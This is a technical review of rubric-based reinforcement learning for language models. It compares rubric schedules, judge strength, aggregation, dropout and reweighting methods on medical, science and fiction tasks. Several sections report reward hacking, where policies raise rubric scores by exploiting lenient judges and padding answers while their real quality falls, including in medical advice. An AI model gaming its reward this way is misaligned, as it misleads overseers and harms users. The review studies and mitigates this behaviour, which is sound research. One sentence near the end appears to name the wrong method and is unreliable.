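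| Reward | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench gain | Consensus subset gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Growing rubric, pairwise | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

For stories, most of the gain came from pairwise comparison, and the growing rubric didn't help without it. For health questions, the growing rubric made the larger difference. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so absolute scores are already fairly reliable. The full method also outperformed training with rubrics written for each health prompt, which gained 13.5% on the full test, slightly less than the full method, but 10.5% on the subset, less than half the full method's gain.

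With the full method, the model kept improving past 1,000 steps, while with the fixed rubric it levelled off within a few hundred. The full method also preserved more variety in the policy's word choices, which GRPO relies on. Professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

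These results favor monotonic schedules, but they don't show that criteria should go from easy to hard. Three runs with the 13 criteria in random order reached FictionBench win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, at least as high as with the planned order. Removing the half-weight rule barely lowered the win rate, to 72.1%. The benefit may come mostly from changing the reward before the policy can overfit to it.

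### When the next criterion is too hard

The main argument against a monotonic schedule is that a weak policy may meet none of the new or tightened criteria. Suppose each rollout has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion. In a group of eight, all of them miss it about 6% of the time. If stricter wording cuts the chance to 2%, all eight miss it about 85% of the time, and the criterion contributes nothing to the advantages in those groups. Under the half-weight rule with yes-or-no verdicts, half of the reward's weight would then go unused. If the judge wrongly passes one rollout, that rollout gets a large reward it didn't earn.

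A fixed schedule can't adjust for this. It adds the next criterion after 100 steps whether or not the policy has learned the last one, and it can't substitute an easier version. According to a caption in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the schedule advances once the current criteria have improved, but the algorithm only counts steps. Motwani and colleagues set the interval to 50 steps for health questions and leave automatic detection of when to advance to future work.

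The harm from an overly hard criterion depends on the rest of the reward. Pairwise comparison reduces it, because even when all eight attempts fail the criterion, one can still be better than the others. Keeping the easy criteria also helps, because a model can earn partial credit from them while the hardest are still out of reach. Li and colleagues added their hard criteria to the merged rubric instead of replacing it, and even the small Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 28.3 to 69.1 on LLMEval-Med through reinforcement learning alone.

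Monotonic schemes, which only add criteria, also cannot remove a bad one. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes its own rubrics after searching for evidence. One first-round rubric gave credit for recommending that a patient take warfarin together with a newer blood thinner while switching between them, which conflicts with standard practice. The second-round rubric replaced this with correct dosing rules. Under a monotonic scheme, the policy would still have been earning points for the wrong advice.

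### Repeated rewriting without steady progress

Mei and colleagues did not use a monotonic scheme. In each round the current policy writes a new set of rubrics for the same 1,000 prompts and trains on them, and the resulting policy writes the next set. Their experiment is still relevant, because it tests whether later rubrics are better than earlier ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they were not consistently better:

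| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 70.2 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
| DeepResearchBench (research reports) | 39.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.0 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard general knowledge) | 77.5 | 74.3 | 78.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.0 | 83.5 | 85.3 |

The dip in round 2 came from the rubrics rather than accumulated training, since it also appeared when Mei and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the starting model on each round's rubrics. They blame criteria that had become too specific. The share of rubrics with numerical thresholds rose from 3.8% in round 1 to 41.7% in round 2. But it was still 40.2% in round 3, when most scores recovered, so thresholds alone can't explain the dip.

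With a 30-billion-parameter model, the team deliberately continued for five rounds. The average training reward rose from 0.24 in round 1 to 0.66 in round 4, but the average score on three research and search tests stayed near 51 for three rounds, then fell to 22.7 in round 4. In round 5, all four rollouts for a prompt became nearly identical, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped.

As a warning sign, the team proposes the share of answers that score either 0 or at least 0.99. For these answers, nearly every criterion is out of reach or already met. This share rose from 5% in round 2 to 20% in round 3, one round before the collapse. Their rule is to stop when the share exceeds both 15% and twice the previous round's value. They report that the rule also worked for a 14-billion-parameter model, but their figures imply a share of only about 6% for that model, which is too low to trigger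 the rule.

None of these experiments compares a schedule that only makes the rubric harder with one that can also relax it. The closest is a baseline in which Motwani and colleagues randomly dropped criteria from a fixed rubric, which kept changing the reward without adding criteria. With absolute scores, this baseline beat the growing rubric on FictionBench, 65.7% to 55.7%, but lost on another writing test, 55.4% to 61.4%. The random changes did not depend on what the policy could already do, whereas CoCA, a later method, raises or lowers difficulty according to the policy's ability.

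## A medical training run where rubric scores rose and judged quality fell

Motwani and colleagues' single-criterion policies eventually wrote worse stories while their scores kept rising. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem with long, demanding rubrics. Their medical policy met more of its rubric than the untrained model did, but judges who compared the two without the rubric usually preferred the untrained model. The rubrics came from RubricHub, which Li and colleagues had deliberately made hard.

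### Judge error and rubric omission

Suppose a criterion asks for advice to stop a drug and a reason for stopping it, and the judge passes an answer that gives only the advice. A better judge would correct that error. But if an answer meets every criterion and also invents a drug interaction, a better judge would still give it the same score, because no criterion in the rubric covers the invented interaction.

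Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately, using a panel of three strong models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). To find judge errors, they compared the training judge's verdicts with the panel's on the same answers and criteria. To find omissions, they had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

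The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, the team trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

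### What the weak judge let through

Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}.$$

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited the criterion at checkpoint $t$, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

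With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean more cheating, because lucky passes make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows. The panel's scores are clearer evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

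HealthBench scores followed a similar path, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then falling to 0.277. The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but the figures in its table give 19%. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. Judge error therefore wasted much of the later training, but the policy still ended up better than it started by these rubric-based measures.

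The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at a similar rate.

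Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write ten answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. A small difference means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. In the same test, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the medical rubric in its prompt, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric.

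### What the rubric left out

For the second comparison, the team used the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The corresponding figures calculated from the paper's table of majority votes, which excludes ties, are 86.3% and 82.2%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but both sets of figures show a large reversal.

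Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weighting helps explain why only completeness improved. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. These are correlations from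 single training runs, and the team did not test whether changing the balance of criteria would prevent the decline.

A stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall rating. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one, and in science it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the stronger one. The drop also depended on the kind of prompt. On HealthBench conversations, the same medical policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

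Penalizing errors might fix this problem, and some later methods write criteria that do so during training. In Li and colleagues' experiment, negative criteria lowered the HealthBench score, but HealthBench may understate the value of such penalties because 76% of its weight rewards answers for what they include.

### How adding up points hides a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal with different models. The team trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with a ByteDance model as the judge and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the results. The medical rubrics again came from RubricHub, so only the training result was tested independently.

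The team scored coverage on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and appropriateness on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case.

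A weighted sum allows this because it scores each criterion separately. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and all weights are positive, its expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$. If mentioning fluids and making the right referral have the same weight, the same increase in the probability of either raises the expected reward equally, but mentioning fluids is much easier to learn.

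The team checked this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, a change no larger than that from a harmless paraphrase.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as one that withholds credit for delaying urgent care. If the criteria in group $k$ hold independently, the gain from making criterion $i$ more likely is

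$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \in k,\; j\neq i} p_j,$$

where $W_k$ is the group's total weight. Take six equally weighted criteria in two groups of three. In one group, the policy meets two easy criteria 90% of the time and makes the right referral 20% of the time. Under a simple sum, the gain is 0.17 for each criterion. Under grouping, it is 0.41 for the referral (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 0.09 for each easy criterion (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9).

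The table compares several ways of using the criteria, averaged over three training runs each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

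Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so aggregation is part of the cause. Shortening the answers barely helped. Giving each answer one overall score, as in the implicit aggregation of *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked about as well in medicine as the new method. Every trained policy in the table remained far below the untrained model. Points still add up across groups, and ProRubric's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. Training a model to imitate the example answers released with RubricHub led to an appropriateness score of 66.3.

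In a repeat of the medical runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of training with the weighted-sum reward. The rubric hardly had time to become outdated as the policy improved, so its flaws were probably there from the start. A method that waits for criteria to saturate before changing them would act too late.

By contrast, Motwani and colleagues trained a policy on rubrics written for each prompt, and it improved on HealthBench's consensus criteria. The studies' different judges may partly explain the conflicting results. On nearly half of the physician criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training judge's family passed the trained policy's answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. Some answers included the key advice but buried it, and the judges differed on whether that was enough.

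### Scores that fall while the total rises

A quality can decline during training even when the rubric rewards it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divided RubricHub's chat criteria into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. While Qwen3-4B trained on the total score, its communication score stopped improving. Criteria about conciseness made up a third of that group's weight, and the score on them fell steadily. The policy could earn more reward by adding material that met other criteria than by being concise.

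The team also calculated the difference between each group's score and the score predicted from the other groups. By this measure, factual reliability declined too. This is weaker evidence than the directly measured fall in conciseness, because the difference can fall even when the actual score holds steady or rises more slowly than the others.

To fix this, they calculate a separate GRPO advantage for each group of criteria and average these with equal weight, so a heavily weighted group can no longer overwhelm a lightly weighted one. The average score on Arena-Hard, a chat test, over steps 400 to 600 was 72.5 with this method, compared with 67.4 with the ordinary sum, and the answers were shorter. Averaging the groups' raw scores instead gave 64.8, because groups with widely spread scores dominated.

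Equal weighting can't reward a quality that the rubric omits. To capture such qualities, Xia and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences and kept only the part of its score that the rubric groups didn't predict. This raised the chat score to 79.6. The preference model, an older kind of reward, reached 77.1 on its own, almost ten points above the rubric alone, so it accounted for most of the improvement in this experiment.

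### Hiding criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) excluded some of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step, without changing the rubric's text. The excluded criteria change from step to step but are the same for all rollouts of a prompt, so the rollouts' scores remain comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list, then earns points only some of the time.

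GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided a stronger check on separate test prompts. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores for steps 400 to 600:

| Policy size | Medical, none hidden | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, none hidden | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
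|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. Hiding 60% made the medical result slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

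The medical gains are also uncertain. Nearly every figure comes from a single run. When the team repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria hidden, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which erases the gain. A variant that hides similar criteria together beat ordinary dropout by 2.8 points in the later pair of runs at this size but lost by 1.1 in the earlier pair. Xia and colleagues provide some independent support for dropout, which improved the average late score on all four of their tests by 1.3 to 4.2 points, though their own method did better on chat and science.

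Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, hiding a fraction $f$ of the criteria multiplies the expected advantage by $1-f$. The policy still moves in the same direction on average, but the noise changes, and it is greatest when an answer's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. This may make shortcuts harder to learn, but hiding criteria cannot penalise an error that the rubric omits. The tests couldn't reveal such errors either, because the stronger judge also scored answers against rubrics.

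### Does some true reward defeat every fixed rubric?

Chen and colleagues write that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is a true reward that has zero correlation with the rubric. This seems to rule out fixed rubrics altogether. They credit the proof to CARMO, a 2025 paper by Gupta and colleagues.

A construction shows why such a reward can exist. With $K$ yes-or-no criteria, there are at most $2^K$ patterns of verdicts, and many answers share each pattern. If half of the answers with each pattern are good and half are bad, the verdicts give no information about quality, so no formula that combines them can produce a score that correlates with it.

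The construction requires that answers that correctly identify an emergency be no more likely to be good than answers that miss it, which is unlikely in medicine. In real tasks, some criteria predict success better than others. Chen and colleagues cite a study of business conversion rates in which some rubric dimensions correlated strongly with the outcome and others hardly at all.

The survey goes further and states that the chance of a fixed rubric matching the true reward approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. That chance depends on how likely different rewards are, which the survey doesn't specify. The survey also uses the result to argue for varying criteria with the task, but instance-specific rubrics already do that without changing during training. The existence claim applies to revised rubrics too, because a rubric still has a finite number of criteria after developers revise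 it 100 times.

### Are judges without a rubric a sound standard?

The claim that the medical policy got worse depends heavily on model judges that didn't see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues told these judges to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The judges' preference for the shorter answers is therefore partly a result of these instructions.

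Such judges can also reach opposite verdicts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of medical comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. Both judges support the finding of a decline in medicine, but the science result depends on which judge the reader trusts.

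*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers with human preference labels, mostly in chat, coding and science. Earlier reward models and judges without rubrics chose the answer that people preferred only 40% to 47% of the time, which is worse than chance. The team had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the figures don't describe ordinary accuracy. But they suggest that judges tend to be too generous to long, polished answers. That bias would have favoured Mahmoud and colleagues' trained policy, which makes its defeat more credible.

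The human evidence in the medical experiments mostly concerns individual criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with about 3,200 expert pass-or-fail verdicts in each subject. On an agreement scale where 100 is perfect, the panel's members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. These scores support treating GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger training judge and GPT-4o-mini as the weaker one. But GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may have been correct.

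Neither medical project had physicians choose between whole answers from the trained and untrained models, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lists human studies as a next step. Motwani and colleagues had people compare whole stories, and they preferred the trained model's. Writing is also the only domain where *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that ordinary rubric training raised appropriateness, by 16 points.

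## Reweighting criteria that no longer separate responses (POW3R)

The medical policies declined partly because their rubrics omitted important errors. A rubric whose criteria are all sound can also fail if, on most of them, the policy's answers all get the same verdict. Several teams have kept the criteria unchanged and adjusted how much each one counts during training.

### How a small difference becomes a full-sized update

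Write $v_{ij}$ for the verdict on rollout $i$ and criterion $j$, $p_j$ for the share of rollouts that meet the criterion, and $W$ for the total weight, with all weights positive. A rollout's distance from the group's mean reward is

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{W}\sum_j w_j\,(v_{ij} - p_j).$$

The terms for saturated and out-of-reach criteria are zero, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales whatever is left. When only one criterion still varies, the advantage becomes

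$$A_i = \frac{v_{ij} - p_j}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}.$$

The weight $w_j$ no longer appears, so when responses differ only on a one-point detail, that detail causes as large an update as a ten-point safety check would.

This can turn a small judge error into a large advantage. Suppose four answers meet all ten criteria of an equally weighted rubric, but the judge wrongly fails one answer on one criterion. The rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.975 and a standard deviation of about 0.043. The advantages are 0.58 for each of the three correctly judged answers and −1.73 for the misjudged one. With correct verdicts, there would have been no update. The push against the misjudged answer grows with group size, since its advantage in a group of $G$ answers is $-\sqrt{G-1}$, or −3.87 in a group of 16.

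Such errors can matter even when they are rare. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of met criteria, at least one of the 40 verdicts in this example is wrong about 55% of the time.

Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, but only to avoid dividing by zero. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) uses 0.0001, which leaves the advantages in the example unchanged to two decimal places.

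Without the division, the misjudged answer would have an advantage of −0.075 and the other three would each have 0.025. In a group whose rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages would be 0.5 for the first two answers and −0.5 for the others. The misjudged answer would therefore get a push about a seventh as strong as an answer in the evenly split group. With the division, its push is 1.7 times as strong as theirs. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the total push towards successful answers as proportional to $p(1-p)$ without the division and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it, where $p$ is the pass rate. As the pass rate rises from one half to 15 in 16, the total push falls to 23% of its starting value without the division and 48% with it.

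Skipping the division also shrinks updates from real differences just as much. If 90% of a rubric's weight is saturated, an answer that is better on the remaining 10% can gain only a small advantage.

### How often the verdicts agree

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how many criteria fail to separate a model's answers before any rubric training. They sampled groups of answers from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B to 1,300 prompts, some from HealthBench and some from their own set of questions about images. Depending on the model and prompts, 17% to 26% of the criteria were met by every answer in a group, and 20% to 33% were met by none. About half of the criteria therefore had no effect on the advantages at the start of training. This was also true of about half of the criteria that humans had weighted most heavily, so the human weights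 didn't indicate which criteria would separate answers.

All the answers in a group can also get the same reward. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, found such ties in 24.5% of 32,653 rollout groups while training Qwen3-8B with RACE, a system that also trains the model to write its own rubrics. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

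In about 75% of groups, all the answers scored at least 0.8. From these figures, about 31% of those groups tied, compared with less than 5% of the rest, so ties were more common among high-scoring groups. Chen, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the tied answers had met every criterion. They inferred this from overall scores, because the judge didn't give a separate verdict on each criterion. The judge was also a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and a lenient judge could produce the same pattern.

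The share of tied groups barely changed during training, from 24.2% around step 50 to 22.4% around step 700, but the average standard deviation within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the training signal from shrinking with it, but also gives each remaining judge error a larger effect.

These rates don't transfer to other projects, because a different judge, prompt set or stage of training could give very different numbers. One set was measured on criteria with untrained models, and the other on whole groups of responses from a model in training whose rubrics were also changing.

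### How POW3R changes the weights

POW3R, a method from Tyagi and colleagues, treats the human weights as describing what a finished answer should contain, and uses them unchanged to score the final model. During training, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how much the policy's recent answers differed on that criterion.

The criteria fall into categories such as truthfulness and completeness, and the factors compare each criterion with the others in its category. After each epoch, POW3R calculates for every criterion of every prompt

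$$g_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j) + 10^{-4}}, \qquad \hat\alpha_j = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\right),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ in the category, weighted by the human weights. The value of $g_j$ is largest when half of the rollouts meet the criterion and close to zero when all or none do. The clip function keeps the result between 0.67 and 1.5, so a saturated criterion keeps some weight in case the policy gets worse at it. The factor then moves a fifth of the way from its old value to the new target:

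$$\alpha_j \leftarrow 0.8\,\alpha_j + 0.2\,\hat\alpha_j.$$

The training reward is the average of the category scores, with $w_j\alpha_j$ in place of $w_j$:

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{j\in k} w_j\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j\in k} w_j\alpha_j}.$$

The $K$ categories always count equally. The formula needs positive weights, so for HealthBench the team rewrote each penalty as a reward for avoiding the fault.

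The three-criterion rubric from the start of the report shows what this does. If all three criteria belong to one category, the factors move towards these values:

| Criterion | Human weight | Pass rate | Target factor | Share of reward before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 0.67 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 1.48 | 30% | 41% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 1.48 | 20% | 28% |

The rewards now spread 38% more widely, but the advantages are unchanged because criteria 2 and 3 still count in the ratio 3 to 2, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the wider spread. Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R widened the average spread by 25% to 37% in their diagnostic, but under standard GRPO that increase alone doesn't show a stronger training signal.

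POW3R does change the advantages when the contested criteria have different pass rates, because it favors the more evenly split ones. It also changes the balance between categories. Suppose criteria 1 and 2 belong to an accuracy category and criterion 3 is alone in a style category. If the categories have equal weight and no factors are applied, criterion 2 controls 19% of the reward and criterion 3 controls 50%, even though people gave criterion 2 the higher weight. This is because criterion 1, which is saturated, takes up most of the accuracy category's share. At the target factors, criterion 2's share rises to 29%.

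Because POW3R favors even splits, a hard criterion that only one rollout in 16 meets gets less extra weight than a criterion that half of them meet, even though that one rollout may be the most useful example in the group. POW3R also can't fix a judge error that is the only difference in a group, because the division restores that difference to full size whatever the criterion's weight. RACE avoids many of these updates by skipping groups whose rewards barely differ.

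### Results, and a puzzle about the early lead

The team trained six policies with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt. They compared POW3R with the ordinary weighted sum and with a category-balanced reward that has no changing factors. Each trained policy's score is the average of three runs, calculated with the human weights. The HealthBench prompts come from the benchmark's hard subset.

| Policy and test | Untrained | Weighted sum | Category-balanced | POW3R |
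|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R scored highest in every comparison, 0.8 to 2.2 points above the category-balanced reward. Nearly half of its total gain over the weighted sum came from balancing the categories, which needs no information about the policy. Training with an all-or-nothing reward for meeting every required criterion barely changed the scores, probably because in most groups every response failed.

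On the image questions, the share of answers that met every required criterion was also higher with POW3R. For the smaller Qwen model, for instance, it rose from 17.9% with the weighted sum to 20.2% with POW3R. On HealthBench, POW3R trailed another reward on this measure for two of the three policies, by about one prompt in 500.

According to the paper's abstract, POW3R reaches the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. These figures are for Qwen3-VL-4B on the image questions, and each ratio compares POW3R with the slower of the two other rewards. POW3R passed a validation score of 46 by step 83, while the weighted sum needed 249 steps and the category-balanced reward 332. Validation ran only every 83 steps, so the ratios are coarse.

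The timing of this lead is hard to explain. The factors all start at 1 and change only after an epoch, which normally means a pass through all the training prompts. The listed settings allow at most 32 prompts per step, so 83 steps would cover no more than 2,656 of the 8,000 prompts. Every factor would still be 1, making POW3R's reward identical to the category-balanced one, yet POW3R already led by more than a point. Either the factors changed more often than the paper describes, or the early lead has another cause, such as chance. This doesn't affect the final scores, but it weakens the claim that reweighting made training faster.

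POW3R also depends heavily on the judge's consistency. The training judge, GPT-5.4-nano, disagreed with a stronger reference judge on 8.6% of 1,000 test verdicts. At that rate, a group of 16 rollouts with eight criteria would contain about 11 disputed verdicts. If the judge answers a vaguely worded criterion almost at random, about half of the rollouts pass, and POW3R treats that criterion as the most informative in its category. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias in the judge would also affect how POW3R assigns weight. A different model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the final answers, which reduces the risk that POW3R merely learned the training judge's quirks, though both judges come from the same family.

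### Giving the most weight to what is still weak

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also moves weight away from saturated criteria, but it treats unmet criteria differently. A judge compares rollouts in pairs and scores each rollout from 0 to 10 on every criterion. For each criterion, the method calculates $P_k$, the group's average score as a fraction of the maximum, with better rollouts counting slightly more. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly $(1-P_k)^2$ and rescales all the weights so their total stays the same.

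If three equally weighted criteria have averages of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, Focal Reward multiplies their weights by 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The criterion with the lowest average then gets 81 times the weight of the one with the highest. POW3R would reduce the weight of a criterion that no rollout meets, while Focal Reward gives it the most. Focal Reward's weighting can work with graded scores, since a response that scores 2 is better than one that scores 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, it would put most of the weight on criteria that no rollout meets, which give the model nothing to learn from.

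The team trained three Qwen models and tested them on six public benchmarks. This is a broader check than POW3R's because most of these benchmarks don't use the kind of rubric the models trained on. Average scores were 1.4 to 2.5 points above those of the best fixed weighting. The paper reports a win in all 18 comparisons, but each comparison uses the better of the method's two versions. The version that starts from equal weights lost once, on Arena-Hard with Qwen3-8B.

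### Estimating one underlying quality

Item response theory is a family of models that educational testers use to work out a student's ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat each criterion as a test question. Criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which describes how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets it with probability

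$$P(v_j = 1) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all of the answer's verdicts, given a prior centered on zero. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the team updates it at every step using the policy's latest verdicts.

This can give different rewards to answers that earn the same number of points. For example, suppose two criteria both have a discrimination of 1, their difficulties are 0 and 2, and the prior has a variance of 1. An answer that meets only the easier criterion gets a reward of about 0.43, and one that meets only the harder criterion gets about 0.61. A weighted sum that assigns both criteria equal points would give the two answers the same reward.

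This reward doesn't use the human weights, so an answer that misses a basic safety warning but has an obscure detail could rank above one that includes the warning but omits the detail, even if the rubric's writers assigned the warning more points. Under the model, every criterion also becomes easier to meet as one shared quality rises. That doesn't fit Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, in which completeness improved while correctness and conciseness declined.

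The method's own tests suggest that the shared quality explains only part of the verdicts. When the model predicted an answer's verdict on one criterion from its verdicts on all the others, it ranked a passing answer above a failing one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging the other verdicts did equally well.

Qwen3.5-4B trained with POW3R met an average of 1.7 percentage points more criteria across four datasets than when trained with the weighted sum. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Each condition had only one training run. The main measure also counts all criteria equally, which suits a method that ignores the weights.

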